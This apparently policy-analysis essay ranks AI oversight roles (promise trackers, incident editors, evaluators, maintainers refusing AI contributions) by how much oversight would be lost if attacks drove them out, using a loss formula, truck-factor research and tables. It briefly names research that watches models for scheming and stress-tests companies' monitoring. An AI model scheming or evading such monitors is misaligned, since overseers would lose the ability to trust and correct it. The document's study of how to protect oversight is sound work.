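| Enforcing the EU's AI Act | EU AI Office | 71 in two units | EU budget | Mainly leaders | EU must assist staff | Nobody else has the powers | No |
| Recording reported incidents | AI Incident Database, OECD | A few editors, plus OECD staff | Donations, governments | Some | Weak for volunteers | Each other, in part | **Probably** |
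| Watching all models for scheming | Three researchers, in one study | 3, not continuously | Think tank | Yes | Think tank | Anyone with funding and the method | **Yes** |
| Finding undisclosed incidents | Kitts and colleagues, two others | 5 | Unknown | Yes | Unknown | Swarmchasers, security companies | **Yes** |
| Tracking companies' promises | The Midas Project, METR | A few | Donations | Yes | Hard to insure | METR, for written policies | **Probably** |
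| Reading safety reports | METR, independent writers | A few | Donations, readers | Yes | Weak for writers working alone | Any expert with enough time | **Probably** |
| Reporting the news | Many newsrooms | Many | Readers, advertising, donors | Yes | Employer or contract | Other newsrooms | No |
| Leading the writing of a company's safety reports | One employee per company, as at OpenAI | 1, with many contributors | The company | Sometimes | The company | A colleague | **Yes** |

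METR performs four of the functions in this table, and it also investigates incidents and advises the EU AI Office. A planner who lists METR as the replacement for The Midas Project is therefore relying on people who already do other oversight work. Barnes told Business Insider that there was far more to do than METR could cover. If several of METR's senior researchers left in the same month, outside testing, stress-testing, promise-tracking and the reading of safety reports would all slow down, although the table lists them as separate functions with separate replacements.

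## Ranking roles by what their loss would cost oversight

Exposure measures what attacks cost the gatekeeper. The cost to everyone else depends on whether the gatekeeper leaves, how much of the work they were doing, and how long it takes to replace them. Oversight loss combines these:

*L* = *s* × *q* × *t*

Here *s* is the share of an oversight function that one person or group performs, *q* is the chance that attacks make them leave in a given year, and *t* is the number of years until someone replaces them. An *L* of 0.5 means that each year of attacks leads, on average, to a loss equivalent to six months of the whole function.

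If 5% of ICLR's 18,054 reviewers left and the others shared their work, each remaining reviewer would write about 4.4 reviews instead of 4.2. For the group that left, *s* is 0.05, but *t* is almost zero because colleagues take over at once, so hardly any reviewing goes undone.

Suppose one person does 60% of the work of tracking whether AI companies keep their safety promises. If that person leaves and nobody takes over for a year, more than half of the tracking stops for that year.

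Trackers can leave the role without being attacked. Zach Stein-Perlman ran AI Lab Watch, a website that scored AI companies on safety, and in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* he called its numbers "much better than any substitute that currently exists". He later turned to research on donations, and there is no sign that an attack was the reason. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, still grades the companies, which replaces part of what AI Lab Watch did. The highest grade in its latest index was Anthropic's C+, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

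### Measuring dependence on a few people

Software researchers measure dependence with the truck factor, the smallest number of developers who would have to quit or be hit by a truck to put a project in serious trouble. *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects* (Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues, 2019) estimated it for 1,932 popular GitHub projects by finding the smallest group of developers who had mainly written at least half the files. The truck factor was one in 57% of the projects and two in another 25%.

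At some point, 315 of the projects lost all of these key developers. Someone new, usually a single person, took over in 128 of them (41%). About 64% of these recoveries came within a year and 23% in the second year, which makes the average wait about a year. The other 59% had not recovered when the study ended, so a *t* of one year is optimistic.

Less popular projects do worse. *Myth* (Nourry, Kondo and colleagues, 2024) repeated the analysis on 36,464 projects and found that 90% had lost all their key developers at least once, and that only 27% of those recovered. But a smaller study cited in the paper put the chance that a developer who leaves will return at 35% to 55%.

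The same measure, the smallest number of people who do half of a function's work, also applies to oversight. The AI Incident Database's *Apps and Summaries* page links to a leaderboard of top submitters and a calendar of their submissions, so anyone could work out how much the database depends on each submitter. The editors who check the submissions are probably harder to replace, but the leaderboard doesn't cover their work.

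Double counting can make a function look safer than it is. *A Global Author-Identity Map for the World of Code* (2026), which calculates a similar measure for 189.9 million projects, warns that a developer with several accounts looks like several people. METR can likewise look like several organisations on a map of AI oversight.

How broadly the function is defined also matters, since almost anyone is indispensable to a narrow enough one. Shambaugh did a large share of matplotlib's code review but a tiny share of all screening of AI-written code.

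### How often an attack makes someone leave

The best evidence on *q* comes from a US political controversy. In 2003 a congressional staffer sent the National Institutes of Health (NIH) a list of grants held by 157 researchers, mostly for studies of sexual behaviour and drug use. Critics called the research a waste of public money. The NIH defended every grant, and nobody lost funding.

Kempner (2008), in *The Chilling Effect*, surveyed the researchers three years later, and 82 replied. Four of them (5%) had changed jobs or moved abroad because of the controversy, though only one said it had ended their research career. Many more stayed but changed their work. About 17% had dropped studies or chosen not to renew them, and half had removed words such as "gay" or "needle-exchange" from their grant applications. Estimates of oversight loss should include these changes too, for example by counting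 a person who drops a fifth of their work as a fifth of a departure.

This suggests a crude way to get from exposure to *q*. If an attack does 40 hours of damage and a supportive institution absorbs half, the target bears 20 hours. With a 5% chance of leaving, that is one departure for every 400 hours of damage that people bear themselves, so

*q* = *E* / 400

where *E* is exposure in hours a year. People don't really quit in proportion to the hours they lose, and researchers who had left may have been less likely to answer Kempner. A different divisor would change every *L* but not their order.

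### The most exposed and the hardest to lose

The table below assumes that one traced refusal in a thousand draws an attack and that each attack does 40 hours of damage. Where there is an employer or colleagues, they absorb half of the damage, or 80% for the track chair, who shares the work with four others. The table leaves out lost jobs. The shares and replacement times are guesses informed by headcounts, and in *L*, a year of a function is 8,760 hours.

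| Role | Exposure a year (*E*) | Share of function (*s*) | Years to replace (*t*) | Oversight loss a year (*L*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main tracker of companies' promises | 48 minutes: 20 signed findings, no help | 60%: few others do it | 1: no deputy | 10.5 hours |
| Lead editor of an incident database | 48 minutes: 20 disputed entries, no help | 50%: small team | 0.5: written guide exists | 4.4 hours |
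| Independent reader of safety reports | 36 minutes: 15 signed critiques, works alone | 30%: few have the time | 1: rare expertise | 3.9 hours |
| Researcher watching all models for scheming | 6 minutes: 5 findings, employer helps | 33%: one of three | 1: no funded successor | 44 minutes |
| Investigator of undisclosed AI incidents | 7 minutes: 3 findings, no known employer | 20%: one of five | 1: few outsiders look | 32 minutes |
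| Maintainer with 300 AI refusals a year | 12 hours: always named, no help | 0.1%: thousands share the work | 1: often no co-maintainer | 16 minutes |
| Lead author of a company's safety reports | 3 minutes: seldom named, employer helps | 50%: many contributors | 0.25: colleague promoted | 8 minutes |
| Stress-tester of companies' monitoring | 2 minutes: 2 reports, employer helps | 50%: one or two per test | 0.25: colleagues can do it | 7 minutes |
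| Research-fraud investigator | 12 minutes: 5 signed findings, no help | 1%: small field | 2: slow to train | 5 minutes |
| Wikipedia administrator using a real name | 2 hours: 100 refusals, editors help | 0.25%: one of about 400 active | 0.5: few new candidates | 3 minutes |
| Evaluator at METR or Apollo | 6 minutes: 5 signed findings, employer helps | 2%: one of about 50 | 1: posts hard to fill | 3 minutes |
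| NeurIPS track chair | 85 minutes: 178 named rejections, five share replies | 0.4%: one small track | 0.25: conference appoints another | 2 minutes |
| Freelance journalist | 29 minutes: 12 signed findings, no help | 0.5%: many reporters | 0.5: sources hard to pass on | 2 minutes |
| Staff reporter | 48 minutes: 40 signed findings, employer helps | 0.5%: many reporters | 0.25: newsroom reassigns | 1 minute |
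| Wikipedia administrator with a pseudonym | 20 minutes: seldom identified | 0.25%: one of about 400 active | 0.5: few new candidates | 33 seconds |
| Maintainer with 50 AI refusals a year | 2 hours: always named, no help | 0.02%: thousands share the work | 1: often no co-maintainer | 32 seconds |
| Government tester or enforcer | 36 seconds: name seldom public | 1%: large teams | 0.5: slow hiring | 4 seconds |
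| Area chair | 72 seconds: name hidden | 0.06%: one of 1,728 | 0.1: others take over | Under 1 second |
| Conference reviewer | 22 seconds: name hidden | 0.006%: one of 18,054 | 0.1: others take over | Under 1 second |

The maintainer with 300 refusals has 15 times the tracker's exposure, but losing that maintainer would reduce oversight only about a fortieth as much as losing the tracker would. *L* measures how much of a function stops but doesn't account for how important the function is. A reader who thinks testing models matters a hundred times more than tracking promises can multiply the evaluator's figure by a hundred, which raises it to about four and a half hours.

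### What would change the order

The tracker probably ranks first, but the order could change if *p* differs between roles, which is likely because the maintainer mostly refuses agents and the tracker mostly criticises companies. At 1 in 50, the highest value that seems plausible for refusals of autonomous agents, the busy maintainer's *L* rises from 16 minutes to about five hours. That is more than the incident editor's or the safety-report reader's but only half the tracker's. If the tracker's *p* were also below 1 in 2,000, the maintainer would come first.

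Changing *c*, the share of damage that others bear, matters less. If the tracker had legal and practical help that absorbed 80% of the damage, the tracker's *L* would fall to about two hours, and only the editor and the reader would then rank higher. The scores for these three roles are so close and uncertain that their order means little.

Shortening *t* can do more. With a deputy who could take over in two weeks, the tracker's *L* would fall to 24 minutes.

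Reviewers rank last whatever the value of *p*. Even if every traced rejection led to an attack, a reviewer's *L* would be about three seconds.

Where evaluators rank depends on whether an attacker targets a person or an organisation. METR has about half of the technical staff in the outside testing row. Suppose a campaign like the one against the Stanford Internet Observatory had a 1% chance each year of closing METR, and rebuilding took three years. The expected loss would be five and a half days of outside testing a year, about 12 times the tracker's figure. METR as a whole would rank below the tracker only if the chance of closure were below about 1 in 1,250 a year.

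### Departures that spread

The table treats each departure as separate, but one attack can drive out several people. If each departure leads on average to half of another, the total doubles, because 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on adds up to 2.

For a small team, the bigger danger is that everyone leaves at once. Suppose three people can do a job and each has a 1 in 50 chance of leaving in a year. If they decide independently, the chance that all three leave that year is 1 in 125,000. If a single attack naming all three had a 1 in 200 chance of driving them all out, the function would be 625 times as likely to stop. A truck factor of three therefore offers much less protection when the three people share an employer or have signed the same accusation.

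Large groups can also share a weakness. The bug behind the ICLR leak exposed reviewers at KDD, ICML and other venues as well, according to *Who Pays for Open Review?* (2026). A conference whose reviewers quit out of fear might therefore have struggled to recruit replacements from the others.

Witnesses to harassment can leave as well as its targets. *Toxic comments are associated with reduced activity of volunteer editors on Wikipedia* (Smirnov, Oprea and Strohmaier, 2023) cites a 2015 survey in which 20% of users who had witnessed harassment said they had stopped contributing for a while, and 5% said they had stopped altogether. The survey was voluntary, so people with strong feelings may have been more likely to answer, but people who had left for good were probably less likely to.

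Smirnov and colleagues analysed 57 million comments on editors' talk pages. In the 100 days after receiving a toxic comment, English Wikipedia editors were active for 1.2 fewer days than the trend among similar editors would predict. Newcomers were much more vulnerable. Those who received a toxic comment after their first or second edit were 1.8 times less likely to continue than those who didn't. In a simulation, attacks on newcomers alone significantly reduced the number of active editors. The toxic comments may not have caused all of the observed drop in editing, because a wider quarrel could have led to both the comment and the editor's departure.

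If gatekeepers react in the same way, an attack could do most of its damage by deterring possible successors. The target might stay, so *q* would hardly change, but *t* would rise for everyone in the role.

Attacks can also make people more determined, as happened with Shambaugh. About 10% of Kempner's respondents said the controversy had strengthened their commitment to their research. Nobody knows which reaction would be more common among AI overseers.

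### Whether others would step in

Many developers don't think their project depends on a few people. In the survey for *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors* (2016), developers of 27 projects disagreed that losing their key authors would cause trouble, and developers of 24 agreed. One who disagreed said "anyone can start contributing if they want to".

Evidence from science supports this objection better. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* examines what happened after 452 eminent life scientists died early. Their collaborators published far less in the scientists' fields, but papers by other researchers increased by 8.6% on average and were disproportionately likely to be highly cited. A prominent person can keep others out, so an oversight function dominated by one tracker might attract new people after that tracker left.

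But outsiders need a reason to step in. Scientists who enter a promising field can build a career there, and developers who rescued abandoned projects most often told Avelino and colleagues that they did it because they used the software themselves. Even users with money don't always help. *Internal Vulnerabilities, External Threats* (2025) quotes an AI engineer who had relied on a data-labelling tool that nobody maintained after its developer graduated.

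McGregor (2026), founder of the AI Incident Database, writes in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that after eight years, the network of companies and governments he hoped would collect and share incidents has not formed as planned. Companies know the most about their own failures, but a written record of harm could help someone sue them. Governments face political resistance to publishing data that makes powerful companies easier to sue. Both obstacles would remain if the database's editors left, so a volunteer or another nonprofit would probably have to replace them.

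Two AI checking tools still depended on people, which weakens the newer objection that AI tools can take over the checking. MIT's *How is AI harming us?* describes a tool that classifies incidents automatically, but it takes its reports from the AI Incident Database and would run out of new material if the database's editors stopped work. MIT had also not completed a systematic test of the tool's accuracy. ICLR's reference checker needed people to confirm what it found.

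These examples may understate what the newest models can do. An AI agent can already compare two versions of a company's safety policy or search a long report for a missing test, which could let one person cover for a colleague who has left. This should reduce *t* for trackers and for people who read safety reports, but it helps less when the work depends on confidential access or a source's trust. Someone also still has to put their name to an accusation against a company and answer for it, which is the part of the job that attracts attacks.

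Money can often replace lost staff, but slowly and at a high price. In *How Substitutable Are Workers?*, Jäger, Heining and Lazarus (2024) studied about 34,000 German firms with fewer than 30 employees where a worker had died unexpectedly. They estimated that replacing a worker cost 65% to 278% of the worker's annual salary, and more where few people had the right skills. METR and Apollo are only slightly larger than these firms, and the skills they need are so rare that METR struggles to fill posts even at very high salaries.

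Writing down how the work is done takes far fewer resources. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines what counts as an incident and explains how to describe allegations without treating them as proven. A new editor could start from this guide instead of working out the rules from old entries.

### Protecting the many or the few

Ranking individuals can make large groups look unimportant. If 5,000 maintainers each refuse 50 AI contributions a year, their individual losses of 32 seconds add up to 44 hours, four times the tracker's figure. Protecting all of them could do more good than protecting the tracker, but only if it costs very little per person, because the same legal cover would prevent about 1,200 times as much oversight loss for the tracker as for one maintainer.

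Changes to rules and software suit roles that many people hold, because they cost about the same however many people they protect. For example, GitHub could let maintainers close a pull request in the project's name, and a conference could delay publishing reviews until its decisions are final. Funding for individuals does more good when it supports people who are hard to replace.

For those few, a funder should usually pay for a deputy before a lawyer. At the assumed rates, attacks would make the tracker leave only once in 500 years. People leave jobs far more often for other reasons, and turnover among American election officials is roughly 10% a year. At that rate, an average of 22 days of tracking would be lost each year because of the tracker's departure. A deputy who could take over within two weeks would cut this to about 20 hours, but legal cover wouldn't help with most departures.

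A conference should protect its reviewers for their own sake, because it asks these volunteers to make the refusals that expose them to attack, and a harassed graduate student may lose weeks of work or a job offer. Losing one reviewer does almost no harm to oversight, however, so a funder trying to preserve the oversight of AI would do better to spend its money on the tracker's deputy.
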